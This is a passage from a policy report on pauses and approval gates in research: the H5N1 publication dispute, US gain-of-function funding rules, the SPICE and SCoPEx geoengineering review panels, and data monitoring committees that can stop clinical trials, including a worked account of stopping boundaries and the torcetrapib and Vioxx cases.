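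The participants preferred full publication, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review its safety. Their agreement is weaker evidence because most were flu researchers. Fouchier and Kawaoka both took part, as did representatives of the institute that had funded them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). Seton Hall University's *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research* raised the question of whether later discussions would include people who thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The United States had not yet changed its position. Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB and attended the meeting, was reportedly disappointed.

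HHS reconvened the board on 29 and 30 March. Both virologists had revised their manuscripts. Board members questioned the two men, heard new data on how the virus was evolving in the wild, and received a classified briefing. They then voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted twelve to six in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications.

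NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons for the split, which was mainly over a factual question. The majority thought that neither paper described a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They wrote that they would have had to reconsider if either paper had. The six dissenters read Fouchier's revised data and concluded that his altered viruses did spread that way and appeared to be as dangerous as the strain he had started from. Kawaoka's paper was less contentious because he had worked with less virulent strains.

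The majority also feared that other governments would see the United States as holding back useful health information, and would cooperate less. Experts who track flu depend on virus samples from the countries where H5N1 circulates, and in May 2011 WHO's member states had adopted a framework for sharing both the viruses and the benefits of studying them.

So the board partly changed its mind about the danger, and partly found that its original proposal could not work because there was no secure way to share the details with those who needed them. Even the majority expected that scientists would soon produce findings too dangerous to publish widely, and both sides called for a secure channel for sharing them. Without one, keeping the details from terrorists also meant keeping them from a health ministry in a country with infected poultry. The journals had recognized this problem in December,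 when they agreed to cut the papers only if such a channel was set up.

The episode is hard to classify as one of the usual outcomes. Nobody overrode the board, and the journals held back both papers until the board withdrew its request after about three months. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier faced a second obstacle unrelated to the board's powers. The Dutch government told him that he needed an export licence to send his paper abroad for publication. It relied on a 2009 European Union regulation that controls exports to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it counted submitting a manuscript to an American journal as an export.

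According to slides from UNODA (2021), the United Nations' disarmament office, the American debate surprised the Dutch government, which saw the export licence as the only instrument available. Fouchier at first refused to apply, but he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence at the end of April 2012, about four weeks after the NSABB's reversal.

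The European Society for Virology (2015) blamed the export licence for the seven-week gap between the publication of Kawaoka's paper and Fouchier's. The licence probably explains only part of the gap, since most of it came after Fouchier had the licence, and the NSABB had asked for changes to his paper but not to Kawaoka's. The society had a better point about the rule's reach, because it was unclear whether Fouchier would have needed permission to publish in a European journal, which readers outside Europe could also have bought.

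Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland sided with the government, which meant similar Dutch studies would also need a permit, as CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported. In the summer of 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling without deciding whether the government had been right. The judges held that the lower court should never have taken the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it.

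The courts thus left open whether researchers need an export licence to publish such work. A Dutch virologist who wanted a ruling would probably have to be refused a licence first, or publish without one and risk prosecution. Few researchers would choose to risk prosecution, and the uncertainty may lead most of them to apply for a licence.

### American funding rules since 2014

Redacting a paper or requiring an export licence for it comes too late to prevent the experiment. The NSABB made this point in March 2012, when it urged that agencies identify such problems early in a project, before a manuscript was ready. As the board met, the US government issued a policy for doing this, which required regular review of federally funded work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

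In October 2014 the NIH went further and stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments while it worked out how to review proposals for them. Concern about accidents had grown, and The Verge Today (2017) reported that government laboratories had mishandled anthrax, bird flu, Ebola and smallpox. The pause lasted until December 2017, when Francis Collins, the NIH director, said that the research helped scientists understand fast-evolving pathogens that threatened public health and develop countermeasures against them. Virologists could again apply for funding, and officials would review proposals case by case.

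In 2024 the government replaced its separate rules with a single policy covering both pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and "dual use research of concern", which is research that others could directly misuse to do serious harm. The policy was short-lived. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to stop supporting "dangerous" gain-of-function research. According to the University of Maine, the NIH said it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest at least until a new policy was in place. Institutions had to search their own grants for work that might qualify as dangerous gain-of-function research.

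The suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, as the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if it could also seriously harm society. These outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. Cobb noted in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) that earlier rules were based on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy applies to any biological agent and depends on what the research might lead to.

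If it is unclear whether work meets the definition, it goes to a new review board of officials and outside experts. The board is supposed to make a recommendation within 90 days. An agency cannot fund the project until the board has done so, but the agency still makes the final decision. Board members must have no conflicts of interest, and the government has to publish their names. The NSABB's critics in 2012 could read its reasoning on two particular papers, whereas the new board will report publicly on its recommendations once a year, leaving out anything sensitive.

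NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspension in place until agencies had issued their guidance and set up the review board, so scientists whose projects stopped in 2025 were still waiting after it appeared. The board was due in mid-October 2026 and guidance for institutions in mid-November. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to appoint their own review committees. On the official timetable, the suspension would therefore have lasted at least twenty months by the time the system was complete.

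### Who had to comply, and for how long

| Measure | Who had to comply | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to redact | Two research groups and two journals, by consent | December 2011 to March 2012 | The NSABB reversed its advice |
| Researchers' pause | 39 signatories; US agencies joined them | January 2012 to January 2013 | The organisers declared its aims met |
| Dutch export licence | Fouchier, under threat of prosecution | Until the end of April 2012 | The government granted the licence |
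| First US funding pause | Researchers with federal money | October 2014 to December 2017 | Case-by-case review replaced it |
| Second US suspension | Researchers with federal money | From May 2025 | Due to end when guidance and the review board are in place |
| US funding ban | Researchers with federal money, and partly their institutions | Issued July 2026 | No end date; officials must review it at least every four years |

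The researchers' pause applied most widely, because flu scientists from around the world had signed it and no government needed to agree. It was also the easiest for participants to leave. The Dutch export licence requirement carried the heaviest penalty but affected only one paper.

Funders imposed the longest halts, but only on researchers who took their money. The 2026 policy reaches somewhat further. A university with any federal life sciences funding must check all its research in the field, including projects that a company or charity pays for, and report any dangerous work to its main federal funder each year. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow the rules, and warns that ignoring them could count against any future application. Its drafters conceded in a footnote that stopping all such research by American organisations would take legislation. Until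 Congress acts, a privately funded laboratory can continue, and so can a foreign one with its own government's support. Researchers may also keep using computers to design new biological agents, provided that no entity of concern takes part.

The NIH had loosened its recombinant DNA rules as the evidence of safety improved, but those who ended the bird flu pauses relied more on the value of the research. In 2013 the researchers argued that governments had largely settled the safety conditions and that the benefits outweighed the risks. One of them told a press conference that the risk of malicious use was quite small, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. Collins justified ending the 2014 pause by citing the usefulness of the work. A later administration weighed the risks and benefits differently.

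### What did the pauses cost?

Virologists defended the research mainly on the grounds that H5N1 might become a pandemic virus naturally. It was already evolving in birds, and health officials needed to know what to look for, they argued. Kawaoka said at the 2013 press conference that some of the changes seen in the ferret studies were already circulating in wild strains, Scientific American reported. Delaying the research also delayed finding the rest. Researchers also expected the results to help officials choose which strains to stockpile vaccines against.

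The six dissenters on the NSABB had answered much of this in advance. They wrote that wild viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones, so officials who focused on the published mutations could miss the ones that mattered. They added that the existing surveillance system could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. They considered the benefits possible but distant, while the means of misuse would be available immediately.

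The disagreement is about how closely the laboratory viruses resembled those likely to arise in nature. If they were similar, the experiments gave useful warning of a threat that existed anyway; if not, the scientists had created a danger that might never have arisen and learned less from it than they hoped. The board's majority thought new field data made a close resemblance more plausible, but some of those data were not public, and the majority admitted that the idea needed more research.

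The claim that the pause did great harm is difficult to support, at least for 2012. The pause covered a narrow set of experiments, and the experts at Geneva said explicitly that other H5N1 research should not stop. The organisers of the pause had reason to dislike it, but they argued that the research was essential without giving an example of a vaccine or warning that the pause had delayed.

The 2025 suspension provides better evidence of the harm a halt can do. It covered tuberculosis research, an odd target for a measure against engineered pandemics because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Huxiu reported that officials had also halted some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. The American Society for Microbiology said the categories in the 2026 policy were so broad that shutting down the research they covered would leave the country less able to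 respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should spend on safer facilities and training instead.

Supporters of the ban reply that some experiments are too dangerous to be worth doing even in a good laboratory. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director said that such research could endanger American lives and presented the explicit prohibition as the first of its kind. The policy leaves room for vaccines and other medical countermeasures. It also excludes from review experiments whose dangerous outcome experts would consider possible but highly unlikely, which might spare much of the tuberculosis work if the policy is read carefully.

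A university may not risk relying on a careful reading of the policy, however, because researchers must state in writing whether their project could qualify. If they fail to recognise and report dangerous results, they and their institution can lose federal life sciences money for up to five years. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of high-risk experiments, thought the wording was so unclear that officials could apply it too strictly or too loosely.

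## Panels that must approve the next step: two climate engineering experiments

Under the 2026 American policy on pathogen research, an agency must wait for a review board's recommendation before it funds a doubtful project. Two groups of researchers had earlier agreed to a similar wait before testing equipment for solar geoengineering. This means cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight into space, for example with fine particles in the stratosphere. It might lower temperatures quickly and cheaply, but it could also disrupt rainfall and distract governments from cutting emissions, and stopping it suddenly could cause very rapid warming.

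In both cases the developer agreed in advance not to fly without approval. Under this arrangement, a panel that can't agree or doesn't meet stops the work just as a no vote would. Neither climate panel ever rejected its experiment, but neither experiment took place. Some AI companies now apply the same approval requirement to releasing models.

### SPICE's stage gate

Most of SPICE, the British project, was desk and laboratory work on which particles might reflect sunlight and how to deliver them. For the outdoor test, engineers wanted to pump about 150 litres of water up a one-kilometre hose attached to a balloon and watch how the balloon and its tether behaved in the wind. The water would have left the hose as a mist and evaporated before it hit the ground, according to *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*.

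The project's funders were late to consider its wider implications. *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* (Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016) traces SPICE to a "sandpit" in March 2010, a five-day event at which researchers who have often never met devise projects together and compete for money. The organisers invited Duncan McLaren, the head of Friends of the Earth Scotland, to be provocative, and he raised the ethics of geoengineering. But they selected only two social scientists, and a senior participant recalled that ethical scrutiny came up at the very end, "when they realised what they'd funded". EPSRC, the main funder, then added a programme of public discussions and required the balloon test to pass a review before it could go ahead.

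The review panel had five members: two sociologists, an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer and McLaren. *Solar radiation management* (Jinnah and Dove, 2025) lists five criteria the team had to meet. Two covered safety, risk management and compliance with regulations. The other three required the team to communicate the project clearly to the public, think through what the technology might lead to, and consult the public and interested groups. The panel gave advice, and the research councils made the final decision on funding.

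On 15 June 2011 the panel interviewed the team and concluded that the team had met the criteria on safety and regulation but needed to do more on the other three, a result the panel called "pass pending". One member later told Murphy and colleagues that the panel had agreed failing one criterion would mean failing altogether, which created some pressure to choose "pending" over "fail". Another had expected to judge a geoengineering technology and was uncomfortable judging a balloon instead.

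People read the phrase as they wished. Matt Watson, who led SPICE, wrote the next day that the team had passed, pending some further effort. In September two universities and one of the funders announced that the test should take place within a few months, and cited the review as evidence that they were acting responsibly. But in November the panel's chair, Phil Macnaghten, and Richard Owen, who had written the criteria, stated in *Nature* that the project remained under review until the panel met again, which it never did.

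By then SPICE was controversial. *The Guardian* had published critical articles at the end of August, and a coalition of campaign groups had written publicly to the energy secretary in September. The funders postponed the test while the team consulted its critics. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) describes 29 interviews and a workshop with campaigners, scientists and others. The team had picked people likely to be critical but constructive, so their views do not represent the public's. They largely agreed that the test posed no direct environmental risk, but its purpose troubled them because a working hose would bring the use of one closer.

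### The patent and the cancellation

A patent application filed before SPICE began made the question of purpose harder to answer. It described the delivery technology and listed two SPICE researchers as inventors, although neither held the rights. Watson said in a statement to the Science Media Centre that the team had learned the details only a year into the project, and that the details had caused many members, including him, "significant discomfort". All the partners had agreed not to patent or profit from SPICE's results. Hugh Hunt, the Cambridge engineer working on the balloon, replied that engineers normally protect their work this way. He said he would have been more afraid of an oil company getting the patents first, and that any income would go to a trust fund for climate charities.

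The team called off the test in May 2012, as Scientific American's *Canceled* reported. Watson cited the patent, the lack of international rules for such research, and time. He personally thought even a harmless demonstration was premature, though many of his colleagues disagreed.

The test could have failed even without the patent. EPSRC had still not given permission, which Peter Cox, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, considered reason enough to postpone. Watson explained that postponing the test amounted to cancelling it, because the results would lose value as the project neared its end. Hunt said the funder had taken a very long time and "we've had enough of waiting". His group turned to flying kites, without water, to see how wind affects a long string.

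When a panel must approve the next step and the grant has a fixed term, an experiment can therefore end without anyone refusing it. The patent's main effect may have been to give the team more to settle before the money ran out.

### Harvard's promise

The Harvard professors Frank Keutsch and David Keith initiated the American experiment, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). They planned to release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, mainly calcium carbonate, from a balloon with propellers and fly the balloon back through the plume to measure how it spread, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*.

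Harvard set up an advisory committee in 2019, and three outsiders chose its chair and helped find its members. One of the three was Jane Long, formerly of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who had praised Watson for cancelling the SPICE test and called for independent, broadly based boards to assess such research. Committee members were unpaid, but Harvard's solar geoengineering programme covered their expenses and offered up to $335,000 for extra activities such as workshops.

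The committee had little formal power. Under the terms in Keutsch Group's *SCoPEx Governance*, Harvard and the researchers intended to respond publicly to the committee's first report before starting any field experiment. They would change, delay or cancel the experiment if they themselves concluded that continuing would endanger Harvard's research programme. They could therefore have responded to a negative report and still gone ahead with the flight.

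The committee's approval became a condition later, when the Keutsch Group asked it to review a test flight over Sweden planned for June 2021 and wrote that "we will not proceed with this flight without a formal recommendation" authorising it. The balloon would carry no particles and no equipment for releasing them. The team wanted to check the winch, propellers, power and communications of a new platform, and pointed out that more than 300 balloons had flown in the stratosphere in 2019. It asked for a decision by 15 February 2021.

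Sweden was chosen late, after an American balloon company dropped out because it could no longer obtain launch services and the pandemic left no other American operator able to launch that summer with a landing on land. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation had been launching balloons from Kiruna, in the Arctic north, since 1974. But Shuchi Talati, who later co-chaired Harvard's committee, notes in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* (2024) that Harvard had intended the committee for an experiment in the United States. The new launch site was also in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people whom nobody had yet consulted.

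### Who stopped the Swedish flight?

Objections began before the committee had decided. On 8 February 2021 opponents wrote to three Swedish ministers and copied the chief executive and the chair of the Swedish Space Corporation (Geoengineering Monitor, *Letter to the Swedish government on planned SCoPEx test flight*, 2021). The Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, also opposed the flight. In the following weeks several environmental groups pressed the government and the corporation to halt it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Geoengineering researchers have halted plans for a balloon launch in Sweden* (2021).

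The committee missed the team's February deadline. At the end of March it advised suspending any test flights in Sweden until it could make a final recommendation based on "robust and inclusive public engagement" there. The Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the launch the same week. Fountain and Flavelle reported in *Test Flight for Sunlight-Blocking Research Is Canceled* that the corporation had consulted geoengineering experts, other stakeholders and the Harvard committee, and that it said it had made the decision in agreement with the committee.

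Either decision would have grounded the balloon. The researchers had promised to wait for the committee and publicly supported its advice, and without the corporation they had no launch site. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for a time, attributes the cancellation to the Saami Council's opposition. She seems right about where the pressure came from. Even if the committee had approved the flight in February, the state-owned corporation might well have withdrawn after receiving the same letters.

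The committee's advice mattered more for what came next because its condition would have applied equally to another operator in Sweden, while the corporation had refused only one launch.

### Three years without a decision

The public consultation never took place. The committee spent its time building a review of engineering and safety, scientific merit, finances, legal compliance and public engagement. In its engagement guidelines, the committee asked researchers to start as early as possible, include social scientists in the team, avoid guessing what communities would worry about, and respond to the concerns they heard. Sikina Jinnah, another co-chair, and some of her colleagues thought engagement needed more work before they could have recommended going ahead, according to UC Santa Cruz (2024).

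Two Harvard vice provosts, Shaw and Stock, wrote in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended the project. On 18 March 2024 Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing it. He told a reporter that it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues", Scientific American reported. Keith blamed critical news coverage and pressure from climate activists, and said the experiment "got blown out of proportion", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard geoengineering project abandoned*. Jinnah and Dove also mention technical problems. The committee was by then one of several obstacles, and nobody has shown that the team would have flown the experiment without it.

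Committee members have described what went wrong. Harvard created the committee after the researchers had been working on SCoPEx for several years, so its members could not influence the early choices, and outsiders suspected that it existed to justify the project. Bedsworth wrote that the committee and the researchers struggled over who should lead public engagement. She also thought that research teams could not act on the advice they received unless they had social scientists on a par with their technical staff.

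The SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) ended its work by recommending that Harvard identify "clear criteria and decision points" for any launch. SPICE's panel had written criteria from the start. In its final report, the Harvard committee called governing individual experiments "extremely challenging" and said it was suitable only where no standard or central system exists.

### Was it worth stopping a harmless flight?

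Some supporters of the research think the committee process ended a test that needed no special permission. Legal Planet's *Solar Geoengineering and Public Engagement Trolling* (2021) described the environmental risk as negligible even for the full experiment, which would have released particles. The Swedish flight would have released nothing. A flight of the same gondola to study ozone would have drawn little attention outside Kiruna.

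Defenders of requiring panel approval reply that physical danger was never the main issue. Stilgoe and colleagues argue that the public will not accept a rule that exempts experiments below a threshold of environmental effect, because people object to where the research is heading. On this view, the committee did what Harvard had set it up to do when it asked what people in Sweden thought before any balloon flew there. Talati considers parts of the committee's work a success and a model that others can improve.

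A team can meet a safety condition by showing, for example, that a winch works. The committee's March 2021 consultation condition had no defined end point, because it did not say who should consult the Saami, by when, or whether the flight could proceed if they still objected. The critics therefore have a strong case about the procedure but a weaker one about the result, since the launch operator had also withdrawn. Bedsworth herself believed the experiment was well designed and responsible.

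The HOME Campaign, a coalition that opposes geoengineering and all such experiments, distrusted the committee for the opposite reason and accused Harvard of using it to get around calls for precaution. The researchers had indeed written that they hoped good governance would increase support for field experiments. But the committee did not approve a flight with no particles, and it presumably would have if it existed only to shield the researchers from criticism.

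Bedsworth reported with alarm that one of SCoPEx's lead investigators had drawn the lesson that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". In April 2024 a team led from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from a decommissioned aircraft carrier at Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. The team had permission from city staff but had also kept the plan quiet to avoid controversy. Secrecy allowed it to run its equipment briefly, which neither SPICE nor SCoPEx managed, but the city council voted to end the experiment after residents and campaign groups found out.

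### Companies without a gate

Hunt predicted in 2012 that someone would eventually carry out geoengineering whether or not governments agreed on rules. No binding international rule prevented it. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty that the United States never joined, invited governments to prevent geoengineering that might affect biodiversity. Campaigners call this a de facto moratorium, but Jinnah and Dove point out that it is voluntary and does not cover small experiments that do not harm biodiversity.

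While SCoPEx was still waiting, Make Sunsets, a Silicon Valley start-up, carried out small-scale geoengineering in Mexico. The Mexican government responded in January 2023 by announcing a ban on large-scale solar geoengineering, and complained that nobody had consulted it. Jinnah and Dove call the episode a "commercial deployment stunt". No committee had to approve the company's activities, and the government learned of them too late to stop them.

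Stardust Solutions, founded in 2023 with offices in Israel and the United States, is developing its own reflective particles with venture capital. It had about 25 employees in 2026. The company says that it will not deploy the particles on its own and wants to give governments the option. It sought outside advice from a single consultant, Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations assistant secretary-general for climate change. In 2024 he recommended that Stardust work as openly as possible, publish its draft code of conduct soon, have outsiders check its science, and consider making its intellectual property freely available worldwide.

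Pasztor reported that Stardust had no fundamental disagreement with his advice. But when Jinnah and Dove wrote in early 2025, the company had not said it would give up exclusive rights to its technology. A patent application had embarrassed the SPICE team, whose members had promised not to profit from their test of a water-filled hose. Stardust's investors funded a company that may own the particles, and the company's code of conduct is voluntary.

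The Harvard experiment was meant to produce public measurements, and neither firm is continuing that work, so the firms have displaced it only in a loose sense. The approval requirements did not cause companies to enter the field, but they stopped the researchers who had agreed to them and left the field to others who had not. By December 2025, Talati was warning in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (2025) of growing investment and calling for accountable oversight of research.

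State legislatures can bind companies as well as universities. Tennessee passed a law in 2024 that bans releasing chemicals into the air to affect temperature, weather or sunlight, and legislators in 19 states introduced similar bills in the first months of 2025. Many of these bills seem to be motivated more by the conspiracy theory that aircraft are already spraying the population than by SPICE or SCoPEx. Jinnah and Dove fear that the bills could also expose ordinary climate researchers to prosecution.

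## Clinical trials: sponsor-appointed committees that can stop a study

Harvard's committee spent three years working out how to judge one balloon experiment, but the experts overseeing a large drug trial usually settle how they will judge its results before the first patient enrols. Their advice can end the trial within a day. They form a data monitoring committee, also called a data safety monitoring board. The trial's sponsor, which is the company, agency or university responsible for it, usually chooses and pays the members. These committees are therefore the most routine example of experts telling the developer who hired them to stop.

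### From charter to decision

The idea of these committees came from publicly funded research. In 1967, advisers to the US National Institutes of Health recommended that a formal committee review the results of large trials as they came in, because the people running a trial might not judge its results objectively, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). Companies took up the practice mainly from the 1990s, as more of them ran trials that counted deaths or heart attacks.

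American regulations require a committee only for emergency research that goes ahead without every patient's consent. In other trials, the sponsor decides whether to have one. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) strongly recommends a committee if patients are at risk of death, a stroke or similar harm. This guidance is due to replace the 2006 version, but FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for drug regulators, is less insistent. Its current guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), states that a sponsor "may consider" appointing a committee. The European Union's version took effect on 23 July 2025, according to FDA Law Blog's *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline* (2025).

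A committee may have as few as three members. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician. The FDA advises sponsors not to appoint people who enrol patients in the trial, who could gain or lose much money from the result, or who have strong views about the treatment.

The committee works under a charter that sets out when it will meet, what data it will see, who may attend and what it can recommend. Either the sponsor or the committee may draft the charter, and the other agrees to it. FDA wants the charter agreed before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. Otherwise critics could suspect that someone had changed the rules after seeing the results.

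In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. A statistician who does know, preferably from outside the company, compares the two groups for the committee. The members discuss this unblinded comparison in a closed session with no one else present except the statistician. The sponsor's staff can attend a separate open session on matters such as recruitment and dropouts. FDA recommends telling the members which group is taking the drug, instead of labelling the groups A and B, so that they can weigh its harms against its benefits.

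The committee usually advises the sponsor to continue as planned. It may instead suggest a lower dose, tighter rules on who can enrol, a pause or an end to the trial. It should give the sponsor only the data needed to decide, because if the sponsor rejects the advice, company staff who know the interim results could bias the rest of the trial.

The sponsor makes the final decision on whether to stop a trial. If it ends a trial over safety, it must tell FDA promptly. If the committee's advice concerns a serious and unexpected side effect, the sponsor must investigate. If the drug could reasonably be the cause, the sponsor must report the finding to FDA and to the doctors running the trial. The doctors or the sponsor must also pass significant new information to the institutional review boards, the ethics committees that oversee the trial at each hospital.

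### Why repeated looks need strict boundaries

Statisticians often measure the difference between two groups with a z-score, the observed difference divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone typically produces). If a drug has no effect, the z-score will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. A trial with one analysis at the end therefore has a 5% risk of a false alarm.

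Suppose instead that a committee looks at the data five times, at even intervals, and stops the trial the first time the z-score passes 1.96. The risk of a false alarm rises to about 14%, or about 19% with ten looks. Each additional look adds less than 5 points because it includes the data from earlier ones.

Early trial results can be misleading, as a trial of the obesity drug Contrave shows. Nissen and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2016 that, with a quarter of the planned data collected, 35 patients on the drug and 59 on placebo had died of heart disease or had a heart attack or stroke. The z-score for that difference is about 2.5, which would look like good evidence that the drug protects the heart. With half the data collected, the counts were 90 and 102, and the z-score had fallen to 0.9.

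To keep the overall risk near 5%, trial planners set higher thresholds for the interim looks, known as stopping boundaries. Write Zₖ for the z-score at look k of K planned looks. The Haybittle-Peto rule, named after papers by J. L. Haybittle in 1971 and Richard Peto and colleagues in 1976, uses one high threshold for every look except the last:

- Stop at an interim look if |Zₖ| ≥ 3.
- At the final look, use roughly the ordinary threshold of 1.96 (1.99 keeps the risk at 5% with five looks).

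Instead of 3, some trials use 3.29, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.001. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug has no effect.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that falls as data accumulate:

- Stop at look k if |Zₖ| ≥ C × √(K/k).

The constant C depends on the number of looks and the acceptable risk. For five looks and a 5% risk, C is 2.04, so the threshold at the first look is 2.04 × √5, or 4.56.

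| Look | Share of planned data | Haybittle-Peto threshold | O'Brien-Fleming threshold | p-value at the O'Brien-Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3.00 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.00 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 3.00 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.00 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.99 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

Contrave's early result would not have crossed either boundary. Both rules also keep the final threshold close to 1.96, so the trial loses little statistical power when the committee examines the data early.

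These thresholds suit a trial that might stop because the drug works. FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less proof to stop for harm, since patients may die if a real harm is missed, whereas a false alarm loses the sponsor a drug. Committees can also recommend stopping for futility, when a trial is very unlikely to show a benefit, though this risks abandoning a drug that works.

A boundary is a guideline, and members may advise continuing after the results cross it, for example if a drug clearly works but a new safety problem has appeared. If they recommend stopping for benefit before the results reach the boundary, and the sponsor agrees, the calculated 5% risk no longer applies and the trial becomes hard to interpret.

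### Torcetrapib

Pfizer hoped torcetrapib would take over from Lipitor, a cholesterol drug that brought in $13 billion a year and could lose its patent in 2010. Torcetrapib raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and a trial called ILLUMINATE tested whether this prevented heart attacks and strokes. About half of the trial's 15,067 patients took torcetrapib with Lipitor, and the rest took Lipitor alone.

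Pfizer's committee checked deaths and other major events every month and reviewed the trial more fully each quarter. In late October 2006 it advised that the trial could continue, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006). On 30 November, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, said publicly that torcetrapib could be among the most important new developments for heart disease in decades, according to Berenson's *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (2006). The next day the committee found that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group.

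The two groups were almost equal in size. If torcetrapib made no difference, each of the 133 deaths was equally likely to fall in either group, and the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the total:

z ≈ (82 − 51) / √(82 + 51) = 31 / 11.5 ≈ 2.7

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 0.7% of the time. The trial's preset boundary for deaths was a p-value of 0.01, which corresponds to a z-score of 2.58 if the test counts differences in both directions, or 2.33 if it counts only harm. The result crossed both thresholds, but if one of the 82 deaths had occurred in the other group, the z-score would have been 2.51, just short of the stricter one.

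A score of 2.7 would not have crossed the Haybittle-Peto boundary, and repeatedly checking a threshold of 0.01 raises the risk of a false alarm above 1%. But the committee had other evidence. Berenson reported similar gaps in heart failure and other problems, and the members had concluded that further data could not make the results favour torcetrapib. The final results supported the committee. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, found that torcetrapib raised the risk of death by 58% (p = 0.006) and of a major cardiovascular event by 25%.

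Pfizer decided to end the trial within a day of hearing from the committee. Berenson reported that the committee called on Friday evening, and Patient Care, a medical news site, also reported that the analysis reached Pfizer late on Friday, although Pfizer (2006) announced that it had heard on Saturday. By 8 a.m. on Saturday, senior executives were discussing the results on a conference call, and less than three hours later they decided to stop. Pfizer began notifying the roughly 100 hospitals and clinics involved that afternoon, told the FDA at 4 p.m., and announced the decision shortly after 9 p.m.

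The committee had recommended ending one trial, but Pfizer ended all its torcetrapib trials and the whole development programme, losing an investment of nearly $1 billion. Its shares fell 10.6% on Monday, according to *Pfizer stock hammered as drug yanked* (Agovino, 2006). The fall cut the company's market value by $21 billion, according to The New York Sun's *Pfizer Shares Fall 11% on Failure Of Cholesterol Drug*.

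Pfizer followed the recommendation, but these sums overstate what it gave up by doing so. The results had already destroyed most of the drug's value, because regulators were not going to approve a heart drug that increased deaths. If Pfizer had continued, it would have spent more money and harmed more patients, with little chance of a drug it could sell. Google Cloud, by contrast, turned down a credit-scoring system that it could probably have sold.

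Other companies continued developing drugs that worked the same way. An FDA official told Berenson that the result wasn't enough to rule out the whole class, particularly drugs that did not raise blood pressure as torcetrapib did. Roche ended trials of its version in 2012, when its own committee found no useful benefit. In 2017 a trial of about 30,000 patients showed that Merck's version modestly reduced heart attacks and related events, but Merck decided not to seek approval. A moratorium on the whole class in 2006 would have prevented researchers from discovering this benefit.

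### Rofecoxib

Merck had sold rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis, as Vioxx since 1999 and was testing whether it also prevented growths in the colon. Bresalier and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005 that 46 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on placebo. In September 2004, a committee recommended stopping the trial. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September, about a week after hearing this. Vioxx sales had been about $2.5 billion the year before, so Merck, unlike Pfizer, gave up a product that was making money.

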